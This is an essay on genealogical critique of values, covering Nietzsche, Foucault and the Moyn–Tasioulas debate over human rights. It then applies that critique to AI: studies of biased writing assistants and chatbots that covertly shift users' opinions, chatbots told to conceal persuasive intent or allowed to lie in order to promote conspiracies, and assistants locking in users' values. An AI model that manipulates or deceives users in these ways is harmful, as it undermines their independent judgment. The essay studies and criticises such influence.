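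The weaker version needs less evidence, but it also gives less reason to blame human rights for inequality, since two trends can grow together without affecting each other. To show that human rights talk made inequality worse, a historian might look for people who would have joined a union or a socialist party in 1978 but joined Amnesty instead. If most of Amnesty's new members would otherwise have joined no political group, the movement took nothing away from the campaign for equality.

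### Tasioulas's reply

In *Human Rights in Heaven* (2014), Moyn asked philosophers what broader purposes they serve when they theorize about human rights. John Tasioulas, one of his targets, answered in *Philosophizing the Real World of Human Rights*. In a passage Srinivasan quotes, Tasioulas objects that Moyn confuses human rights, which are moral demands, with people's fallible attempts to meet them. He says we might as well complain that justice, mercy and love have not done enough to change the world.

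This is a good answer to the complaint about foreign policy, because a norm's validity doesn't depend on what people do with it or fail to do. If a government invades a country for its oil and says that it is stopping torture, its dishonesty doesn't show that torture is acceptable. Adam Etinson (2018), in *Human Rights: Moral or Political?*, the volume that contains the exchange, points out that slavery violated human rights even when most of the world thought it permissible.

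Tasioulas's distinction still allows criticism of human rights institutions, and he criticizes them himself. In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law* (2019), he calls it a kind of idolatry to confuse these institutions with the morality they are supposed to advance. In an essay for the New Statesman, he gives an example of the harm they can do. Brazil and Colombia have made health a constitutional right, and patients who go to court there often get scarce treatment ahead of people who need it more urgently but are too poor to sue.

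Croesus is harder for Tasioulas to deal with, because Moyn stipulates that Croesus fulfills everybody's human rights perfectly, so nobody can blame the remaining inequality on how people have applied them. Tasioulas could answer that human rights are only one part of justice, and that some other principle condemns Croesus. But Moyn could accept this, since he says himself that a hammer is no worse for being useless when a job needs another tool. He worries that idealists now turn to human rights for every problem.

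Jeffrey Flynn (2018), in *Genealogies of Human Rights*, thinks Tasioulas and Moyn are talking past each other about the function of human rights. This seems right, because Tasioulas asks what rights people have, while Moyn asks what happens when activists and governments put most of their moral hopes in human rights, and someone could agree with both. Etinson suggests that if a morally justified right turns out to have bad effects, we may have reason to rethink how, or even whether, to build institutions around it and encourage people to believe in it.

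### Nietzsche's slave revolt

Moyn later wrote a book about the Christian sources of human rights. Bok's *Did the Christians Ruin Rights?* places it in the tradition of Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Nietzsche tells how ancient nobles called themselves good, meaning strong, brave and highborn, and called everyone else bad, meaning common. The people under them hated them but could not fight back, so, led by priests, they began to call the strong evil and those who harmed nobody good. People who couldn't take revenge now said they didn't want to, and cowards could call themselves patient. Nietzsche compares them to lambs who call birds of prey evil and whatever is least like a bird of prey good, while the birds bear the lambs no grudge and enjoy eating them.

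Philosophers disagree about how this story is supposed to challenge Christian morality. Srinivasan describes two readings on which Nietzsche exposes a mistake. Peter Kail thinks Nietzsche calls Christian moral beliefs into question by revealing their true origins. If resentment would have produced these beliefs whether or not they were true, Nietzsche's argument resembles Xenophanes' joke about the horses. Geuss thinks Nietzsche shows that Christians have a false belief about where their values came from. They suppose that their morality began in love, and when they learn that it began in hatred, they will predictably lose confidence in it.

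A Christian might lose confidence for no good reason, as the villagers who stopped boiling their water did, but sometimes the loss is reasonable. As Matthieu Queloz explains in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, people claim authority for some practices because of how they began. Catholic bishops, for example, trace their authority to the Apostles through an unbroken line of predecessors. A historian who found a gap in that line would undermine their claim by its own standard, without committing the genetic fallacy. Similarly, a Christian who says that we should love our enemies *because* a loving God told us to has made the origin of this rule part of her argument. But if she says we should do it because it ends feuds, Nietzsche's story gives her no reason to change her mind.

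On Srinivasan's reading, Nietzsche is largely indifferent to whether Christian morality is true. He objects that it tames the "higher men", the few people capable of greatness. For instance, a gifted composer who learns that pride is a sin may never attempt his best work. *The Gay Science* supports her reading, since Nietzsche says there that even if a morality grew out of an error, discovering this would have no bearing on its value.

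### What our values do, and what else we might do with them

Michel Foucault, a French philosopher and historian who followed Nietzsche, contrasted his genealogies with ideology critique. He disliked the term "ideology" partly because it implies a contrast with something true, and he did not want to judge the ideas he studied by how good they were as knowledge. According to Srinivasan, he asked which practices a set of ideas supports, how people use it to exercise power, and what kinds of people it creates. For example, when nineteenth-century doctors began to describe the homosexual as a type of person, they gave others a new reason to watch him and gave him a new way to think about himself.

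This is close to what Geuss calls functional critique, except that Foucault did not set out to show that the ideas were delusions. But if a value's present effects are what matter, it isn't obvious why the critic needs history. A sociologist could study how Christian morality affects composers today without mentioning ancient slaves.

Srinivasan gives two reasons for telling the history. It can show why a value survived, and so whether its effects are part of the explanation or a coincidence. It can also show how people changed their values in the past, which may help us change ours. She calls this "worldmaking", meaning that we change the world by changing how we represent it. In 1955, after white men in Mississippi murdered her fourteen-year-old son Emmett, Mamie Till displayed his body in public. Srinivasan thinks she was trying to make people see Black boys as vulnerable children instead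 of threats. In Nietzsche's account, the slaves succeeded at something similar when they got even the masters to think of themselves as evil.

Most attempts to introduce a new description fail because the people who would lose by it also have to accept it. Srinivasan also warns that systems of domination can survive a change of vocabulary. For example, an employer may start saying "team member" instead of "servant" but still pay the same wage.

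The criticism avoids the genetic fallacy because the critic concludes nothing about whether the value is correct. But she needs a separate standard for calling its effects bad, which she cannot get from any history. Nietzsche and a democrat could agree on every detail of the slave revolt, including that Christian morality restrains the strong for the benefit of the weak. They would still disagree about whether this counts against Christian morality, as Nietzsche thinks, or in its favor. Similarly, someone who thinks justice requires only that everybody have enough could accept all of Moyn's history and find nothing wrong with Croesus.

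Srinivasan discusses the American feminist lawyer Catharine MacKinnon, who refuses to name such a standard. MacKinnon holds that male power has shaped even people's idea of objectivity, so she distrusts any standard presented as independent of that power. When opponents ask how feminists can then criticize the world men have made, she answers that feminism does so without an account of how this is possible. Srinivasan has some sympathy for this answer, because the most effective worldmakers often just describe the world as they see it and leave the theory for later. That may well explain how MacKinnon persuades people, but it doesn't settle whether they ought to agree with her. Srinivasan herself remarks that the most successful worldmakers of the moment may be on the political right.

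Concepts provide a clearer case of criticism that doesn't depend on falsehood, which Brian Epstein defends in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*. Until 1991, for example, English law generally did not treat a husband who forced his wife to have sex as a rapist. A lawyer who said that such a man had not committed rape was stating the law correctly, but his concept of rape left out what had happened to the wife.

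The history of that concept helps us criticize it. The exemption for husbands goes back to Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge who held that a wife consents once and for all when she marries. Once we know this was the reason for the exemption, we can ask whether we still accept that reason. If we don't, and nobody can offer a better one, we should change the concept. We reject the exemption because of what we now think about consent, and we use the history only to find the reason we need to examine.

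### When an origin supports a value

History can also count in a value's favor. Queloz argues that we have a reason to keep a practice if it answers a practical need we still have. One of his models is Williams's account of truthfulness. We can imagine a small group whose members depend on one another for information, where only a woman on a hill can see whether the river has flooded. The others need her to look carefully and report honestly, the two virtues Williams calls Accuracy and Sincerity. But if she tells the truth only when it benefits her, they can't rely on her when she wants the last dry field for herself. The group therefore does better if its members care about truthfulness for its own sake.

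This argument gives us a reason to value truthfulness without showing that any particular belief is true. Queloz thinks it avoids the genetic fallacy because the origin matters only for what it reveals about the purpose of the practice. But purposes change, and Nietzsche warned that we may learn little about the later uses of a custom such as punishment from the reason it first arose. Nicholas Smyth raised a similar objection in 2017 against several recent genealogies of morality, whose claims about what morality does now rest on what it did originally. If moral rules arose to keep the peace in small bands where everyone knew one another, they may do something quite different in a city of ten million. Queloz calls this problem "continuity failure".

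His answer is to begin with needs that people have in almost any society. The group by the river is a simplified model, not prehistory, and people in a large city depend on strangers for information even more than the group's members depend on the woman on the hill. But if we can see the need today, the story of how the practice arose seems superfluous, as the philosopher Colin McGinn has suggested. Queloz replies that the model explains why a merely useful kind of truthfulness would break down, and that real history can then explain the forms truthfulness has taken since, such as the Romantics' demand that people be authentic. This is a good defense of the story as an explanation, but the justification still comes from the present need, whatever the history was.

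A need can also last for centuries but belong to only a few people. Kings have always needed obedience, but that is no reason for a farmer to value it. Truthfulness is easier to defend because nearly everyone needs reliable information. So a defender of a value has to say whose need it meets and why other people should care, just as its critic has to say what is wrong with its effects.

Moyn's history of human rights could support a defense of this kind. In the 1970s, activists took up the cause of dissidents in Eastern Europe and of people whom Latin American dictators had imprisoned or tortured. These victims needed a way to appeal to strangers abroad, and other people need one now because governments still imprison and torture their critics. Activists later applied the same ideas to poverty and economic development, where Moyn thinks it is much less clear that they are the right tools.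 An Amnesty volunteer who learned this could go on writing letters for prisoners, for reasons she can state, and might also start campaigning to tax the very rich.

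## Opinions formed with AI: what the experiments show about cause and endorsement

Researchers can estimate how an AI system affects the opinions people form while using it. They give some people a system that leans one way, give others a system that leans the other way or none at all, and compare what they think afterwards. No such comparison is possible for Amnesty International's members in the 1970s, because nobody can rerun the decade without the organization to find out what they would have believed instead.

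Suppose a mother is writing an email to her school board about standardized tests. An AI assistant suggests ways to finish her sentences, and most of its suggestions favor the tests. She accepts a few and ignores the rest. When she finishes, she has a higher opinion of the tests than when she started. We would like to know whether the assistant changed her mind, whether she realizes it, and whether she would keep her new opinion if she knew.

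### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favorable to social media in one group and critical of it in the other. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word or keep typing.

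People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the opposite direction. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but it persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

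Because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, we can be fairly confident that the assistants caused the difference. But we can't tell from an average whose mind changed. If the favorable assistant never turned anyone against social media, about 35 of every 45 people who approved would have approved anyway. A critic who told each of those 45 that they approved only because of the assistant would be wrong about more than three-quarters of them.

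Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Mor Naaman and others dealt with this problem in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes both experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests. On a five-point scale, those whose AI assistant suggested text favoring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

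In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after the researchers had recorded their opinions. People who had a biased AI assistant shifted from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while the opinions of people without one did not change.

An assistant may influence even people who reject its suggestions, by changing which subjects they think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) compared the topics in 1,290 writing sessions about social media. A favorable assistant often brought up global connections and access to news, a critical one brought up addiction and bullying, and people's writing shifted toward the topics their assistant raised. The mother might delete a suggestion about how tests expose failing schools, write about failing schools in her own words, and never get to the weeks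 her son spends on test practice.

### What the writers noticed

In the social media experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Even so, only 30% of the participants who disagreed with that side noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, and only 10% of those who agreed with it did. Only about 20% of those who disagreed and 34% of those who agreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues likewise found that most people considered their biased assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

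The answers about balance are better evidence of unawareness than the answers about influence. Anyone who calls a one-sided assistant balanced is mistaken, but a person who says it didn't change her mind may be right, because it changed only about one survey answer in ten. In the social media experiment, more people admitted to some influence than changed their answer, so everyone whose answer changed may have known why. To find out who was wrong, researchers would have to compare each person's denial with her own change of opinion. The experiment that recorded earlier opinions makes this possible, though some people's opinions would have changed in those weeks even without the assistant.

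If the mother's opinion did change and she thinks she reached the new one on her own, she has false consciousness in Engels's strict sense, though she could still be right about the tests.

### Telling people about the bias

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues came close to running the reflective test on real people. In the experiment with four topics, they warned some participants before writing that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterward. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the result surprised her because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

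A mother who learns about the bias and keeps her new opinion may well endorse it. Perhaps the suggestions drew her attention to a side of the question she had neglected, and she decided it matters. But she would give the same survey answer if the disclosure had no effect on whatever changed her mind.

Williams-Ceci mentions several ways this could happen. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to match it because they dislike being inconsistent. Or the assistant's points may come to mind first. In each case, when the mother asks herself whether she really believes in the tests, she relies on the letter she has just finished or on the points the assistant supplied. She is then in much the same position as the farmer who judged one of the church's lessons by another.

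She may also accept that the assistant was biased but not that it affected *her*. A general notice about bias doesn't show that her opinion changed, and Geuss's argument requires her to understand how she formed her belief. The readers in Vavova's pet-therapy example at least knew that the priming worked on everyone who received it.

Researchers could separate endorsement from a failed disclosure by showing the mother her answer from weeks ago next to today's, and then giving her the best arguments that the assistant left out. If she still favors the tests and can explain why those arguments don't persuade her, that would be fairly good evidence that she endorses her view. If she returns to her old opinion, she had probably kept the new one only because she wasn't thinking of the other side. People who never used the assistant would also have to read the same arguments, since good arguments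 against the tests might move anybody.

Disclosing a chatbot's instructions did reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in Britain talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who received no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, as European Union law has required since August 2026. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

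The label probably failed because participants already knew they had talked with an AI. At least 98% of every group knew this, including the group without a label. Labels also failed on written messages. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

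The people who read the instructions reported arguing back more, but they read them before the conversation, when they had no new opinion to give up. The result shows that people resist an argument more if they know its purpose. It does not show whether someone the chatbot had already persuaded would change her mind back on learning its instructions, which is the question in the reflective test. A person can also stand by an opinion while objecting to how someone else got her to hold it. Those who read the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable, although on average they had still moved toward its policy.

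A smaller shift in opinion doesn't always mean better judgment, either. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and for the view that academic economists share, with instructions not to make up evidence. It persuaded people less if they had first heard that it was politically biased. Some of those who heard this presumably kept a mistaken belief that they would otherwise have dropped.

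It isn't clear why a warning helps against chatbots but not against writing assistants. One possible reason is that a person can dispute a chatbot's claims, whereas a writing assistant's suggestion may become part of her sentence before she has thought about it. But the warnings also differed, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the chatbot's instructions, while Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned of bias. Sometimes there is no persuasive purpose to disclose. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that people's opinions shifted even when the system had no explicit instructions to persuade them.

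### Open and covert argument

A system that openly argues for something can change opinions a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. On ten questions of British policy, AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points out of 100, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics themselves and prepared for hours, moved it by about 8. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a professional fundraiser.

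Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This doesn't show whether people had come to reject what they heard or had forgotten it. Other effects may not involve people changing sides. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations left people less confident of their political views for up to 21 days, but did not measurably increase confidence, even when the AI was trying to.

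Covert argument seems to do much less in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for the single open conversation.

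Velez and his colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have appeared outside them.

This is reassuring about chatbots, but it does not show that covert influence is always weak. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and few people chat about economic policy every day. The biased writing assistants were also covert, and in the social media experiment they moved opinion about six times as far as the covert chatbot did. Their users had to write about the issue and took the survey soon afterwards. The chatbot also always argued against people's existing views. An assistant that agrees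 with its user may have an easier task, and in the social media experiment people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that shared their view.

### Reasons, true and false

Influence that people can see is not automatically better than influence they can't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them to get round this process. Suppose the assistant suggests that tests help universities find gifted pupils at poor schools, and the mother checks and finds that they do. Her new opinion still began with a biased assistant, but she has a reason to give the school board, which the board can check without asking where she got it. If her opinion had shifted without such a reason, she would be unable to defend it after learning that the assistant was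 biased.

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues tried to find out which of these happens. In the experiment on standardized tests, one group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing unaided, while another wrote with the assistant's suggestions. The list changed opinions less than the suggestions did, so the information in the arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because people may skim a list and pay more attention to an argument that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

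Information matters a great deal in conversations. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined how talking with an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the reduction from an AI that was trying to persuade. Cutting the AI's messages to about half their length also made no clear difference. The effect was much weaker only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or counterarguments.

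Hackenburg and colleagues also trace the AI's advantage over debaters to the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters.

However, the claims don't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate ones did. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They were responding to what looked like reasons but sometimes weren't.

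In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth, although arguing against the theory did produce more of the very large changes of mind. People trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. When the researchers told the AI to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model almost always refused to promote them.

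An opinion formed in such a conversation therefore has a truth-indifferent origin if the AI would have argued just as successfully for the opposite. Whether it could depends partly on its operator's instructions, which users can't easily infer from its arguments. Every claim in the mother's letter could be true, but if they were selected the way a defense lawyer selects evidence, she would still have no idea how strong the case against the tests is.

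Users could make up for some of this by arguing back, but they may be less inclined to do so with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier experiment in which it made little difference whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI.

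Costello and colleagues also found that corrections after the conversation could reverse the belief the AI had created. The disclosure that failed with writing assistants was a notice about bias, which gave people some information about where their opinion came from. People who read a correction learn instead what is wrong with the claims that supported their belief. Someone who drops a belief on learning that its supporting claims are false probably held it because of those claims. We know less about why the writers held their opinions, so it is harder to say what would have changed their minds.

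### Who gains from the shift

None of these experiments measured whether a change of opinion serves anybody's interests. Researchers chose which side the assistants took, often at random, and participants' survey answers did not keep anyone in power. The donation experiment comes closest, because Save the Children received real money. But the charity has no power over the donors, and helping it is not the same as supporting domination.

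Hackenburg and colleagues suggest how AI persuasion could favor the powerful. Governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns might have the best systems, and the companies that build those systems could decide which positions they argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might equally help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Their experiments can't show which will happen, because that depends on who uses these systems and whom they reach.

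To call the mother's opinion ideological, a critic would have to find out who gave her assistant its bias, or whether the bias was accidental. The critic would also need to know what people do because they share the opinion. If a company sold both the tests and the assistant, and towns where many parents use the assistant bought more tests than similar towns where few do, that would be evidence that the opinion benefits the company. The critic would still have to explain what is wrong with the company's power over the schools, and the mother might still have good reasons for wanting her son to take the tests.

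## Public values that guide an AI after being shaped by it

Suppose an AI company asks a thousand people what its assistant should value, and promises to train the next version on their answers. One respondent is a nurse who has used the assistant for four years to plan meals, settle arguments and draft complaints. She says that it should be balanced and not lecture, and that the engineers who understand AI should make its rules. The company can now say that it follows the public, but a critic will ask which of these values the nurse already had and which she picked up from the assistant.

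The king cited his subjects' consent only to justify his rule, but the company also uses the nurse's answers to build the next assistant, which will then talk to her for another four years. The experiments with writing assistants and chatbots ended after measuring people's opinions, so they did not include this feedback.

### Who has been asked

Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, partly on a "constitution", written principles for how it should behave. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that tries to give the public a say in technology, to find out what principles the public would write. According to Democracy Technologies, the project took no money from AI developers and kept editorial control.

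*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which a sample of 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organizers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive entries, which left 275 rules. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and each rule's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other. A rule supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cutoff of about 0.723. A rule with 99% and 50% support would score only about 0.5, so strong support from one group was not enough.

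About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making the AI accessible, for example to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language, but the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

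ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, so few participants could have had their values shaped by years of use. That was no longer true in 2025, when OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four AI-generated answers to each of several prompts the company had chosen. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

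OpenAI's staff decided which changes to make. They declined to allow political messages tailored to particular groups, and put off allowing erotica for adults. They did not check the final proposals with the participants. They also said they would be less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

The newest exercise consulted selected experts and clergy rather than a sample of the public. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reported discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the current document as the company's own vision. OpenAI revised its Spec in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among the values the Spec now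 rests on. In March, OpenAI had said that the Spec changes as the company learns more about what users prefer, so users' preferences can influence it even without a survey.

### How an AI could shape its own target

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), models how people and their AI assistants might influence each other. Each person in the model has an assistant that keeps an estimate of her values and gradually updates it toward what she values now. The assistant acts on this estimate, which pulls her values back toward it. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and she learns from experience which values suit them.

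Their equations imply that her values will lag behind those that suit her circumstances. If we leave out her friends' influence and random changes, the steady gap is (v/w) × (1 + α/λ), where v is how fast circumstances change, w is how strongly she learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls on her, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. The assistant widens the gap because it pulls her towards an outdated picture of herself. If v is 1 point a year and w is 0.5, she stays 2 points behind without an assistant. With an assistant, if α is 0.4 and λ is 0.2, she stays 6 points behind.

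Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. They also describe "trust traps", in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, even though both are out of date.

The model assumes that assistants influence values, so it isn't evidence that they do. It also doesn't predict that the nurse will come to favor the company, because the assistant pulls her toward her own past. Tomašev and colleagues mention earlier work on another danger, that AI agents may acquire a hidden incentive to make people's preferences more predictable. But a nurse who predictably distrusts AI companies would satisfy that incentive too.

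Asking people about their values can change those values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often work out a preference only when somebody asks for it, and that making a choice changes what they prefer afterwards, mostly when they had no firm preference before. The nurse may never have wondered who should make rules for AI until she had to rank four answers to that question. The survey would then record an opinion it had helped her form as if she had already held it.

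*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people whose AI carries out all their wishes could still lack control if the AI had also determined those wishes.

### Is a choice passed off as a necessity?

An epistemic critic looks for faults in how a company presents its AI's values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most never define values, and that many use people's preferences in place of values. They argue that treating alignment as a technical problem helps developers evade accountability.

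Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, similarly object that companies claim to align AI with "human values" without specifying which. They analyzed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wanted from AI. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for. The 49% who did ask for it disagreed about what it meant: some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. The company has to choose among these, and if it calls the result "human values", it presents its own decision as a fact about humanity.

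To support this criticism, the critic has to show that the company had a choice and suggested that it didn't. The 2023 exercise is good evidence that Anthropic had a choice, because a model trained on different principles was just as capable. There is less evidence that these companies hide that they have a choice. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's summary of that exercise, says that a small number of developers set the values of AI with little public input. OpenAI began its 2025 report by saying that no single institution should define how an ideal AI behaves. The word "constitution" may be more misleading than either statement because, as LawAI points out, these documents do not come from a democratic process that would signal people's consent.

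A real technical limit can also turn into a choice without anyone noticing. In 2023 the organizers removed the rule "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. An assistant that can send email could report it, so a company that still left the rule out would be making a decision about privacy and policing. Users who remember the old explanation might still think the engineers had no choice.

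### Does the value keep the company in power?

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes how AI is becoming the means by which citizens read, deliberate and decide, while a few private firms write its rules. A functional critic has to show that a value such as "leave the rules to the engineers" helps these firms keep this power. If she also says that the value persists because it helps them, she needs to identify a mechanism, as Marxists needed to when they explained workers' beliefs about wages.

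The company might spread support for self-regulation on purpose. Internal training documents, or a comparison of how different companies' assistants discuss regulation, could show this. But some companies may not want to regulate themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A critic could reply that a large company may benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but she would then have to drop the claim that the company gains from people's belief in self-regulation.

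Training on users' approval is another possible explanation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but reward it more for agreeing with them than for correcting them. Commercial pressure then pushes companies to build assistants that agree. This could explain why the nurse's values harden, but not why they would suit the company, since an assistant trained to win her approval would also agree with her if she wanted AI companies broken up.

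Approval could still favor the company if the people who rate answers already trust AI companies, as enthusiastic customers might. Their ratings would train an assistant that other people use too. Researchers could test for this by asking the same model, before and after this training, who should regulate AI. If it leaned toward self-regulation only after the training, the ratings would be the likely cause.

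A company may also select among the values people express based on what makes money. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" in a company's statistics and then quarterly revenue. OpenAI's handling of erotica looks like an example of such selection. After putting off the request for it in August 2025, the company announced the feature in October, amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 it was retreating from the plan and concentrating on business customers, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Axios also reports technical problems in testing, so money may not have been the only reason for the retreat.

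This case shows a company choosing which of the public's wishes to act on, not changing what the public wishes for. Commercial selection could explain the nurse's trust in engineers only if assistants that made users skeptical of AI companies lost customers or were withdrawn, while assistants that made users trusting survived.

Feedback could arise without a plan or a bias in the market. The assistant makes a value more common, people express it in the next consultation, the company writes it into its principles, and the next assistant spreads it further. The last steps are plausible, because Lawfare reports that training on documents that state such principles measurably changes how models behave. The first step is less certain, because most of the effect in the persuasion experiments faded within months, though an assistant that people use every day might keep renewing it.

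### Would people hold the value without the AI?

Neither large consultation can show whether AI had already shaped the values its participants expressed. The 2023 consultation excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because early trials without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was a sensible way to get useful rules, but it removed the people least exposed to AI. OpenAI recorded how much its participants used AI, so researchers could compare heavy users with light ones. But heavy users may have trusted AI companies before they started using AI, so a difference between the groups would not show that AI had changed anyone's values.

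Rankings don't contain this information either. Edelman and colleagues point out that if someone puts career before relationships, her preferences look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They want AI developers to represent people's reasons as well as their choices.

OpenAI's 80% figure therefore has at least two explanations. The Spec may describe what people wanted all along, or people may have learned from ChatGPT what a good answer looks like. The model that applied the Spec had also been trained on human preference data, which could have raised the figure. If years of use would lead people to agree with *any* reasonable-sounding Spec, their agreement has a truth-indifferent origin and is little evidence that this Spec is right.

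A better study would record people's values before they had an assistant, then randomly assign them assistants trained on different principles. If each group came to prefer the principles of its own assistant, the assistants would be the cause. The researchers would then test which values people keep, as with the mother's opinion of standardized tests.

### Two values that the same AI made more common

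In a hypothetical study, half of 2,000 people use a company's assistant for two years and the other half use none. Some people in each group then read about how the assistant affected its users, along with the best arguments on the other side.

| Value | Support without the assistant | Support with the assistant | Support with the assistant, after disclosure and counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
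| AI companies should set their own rules | 30% | 42% | 33% |
| People should eat less meat | 30% | 42% | 41% |

The assistant made each value more common by 12 points, so a critic who looked only at causes would have to treat the two values alike.

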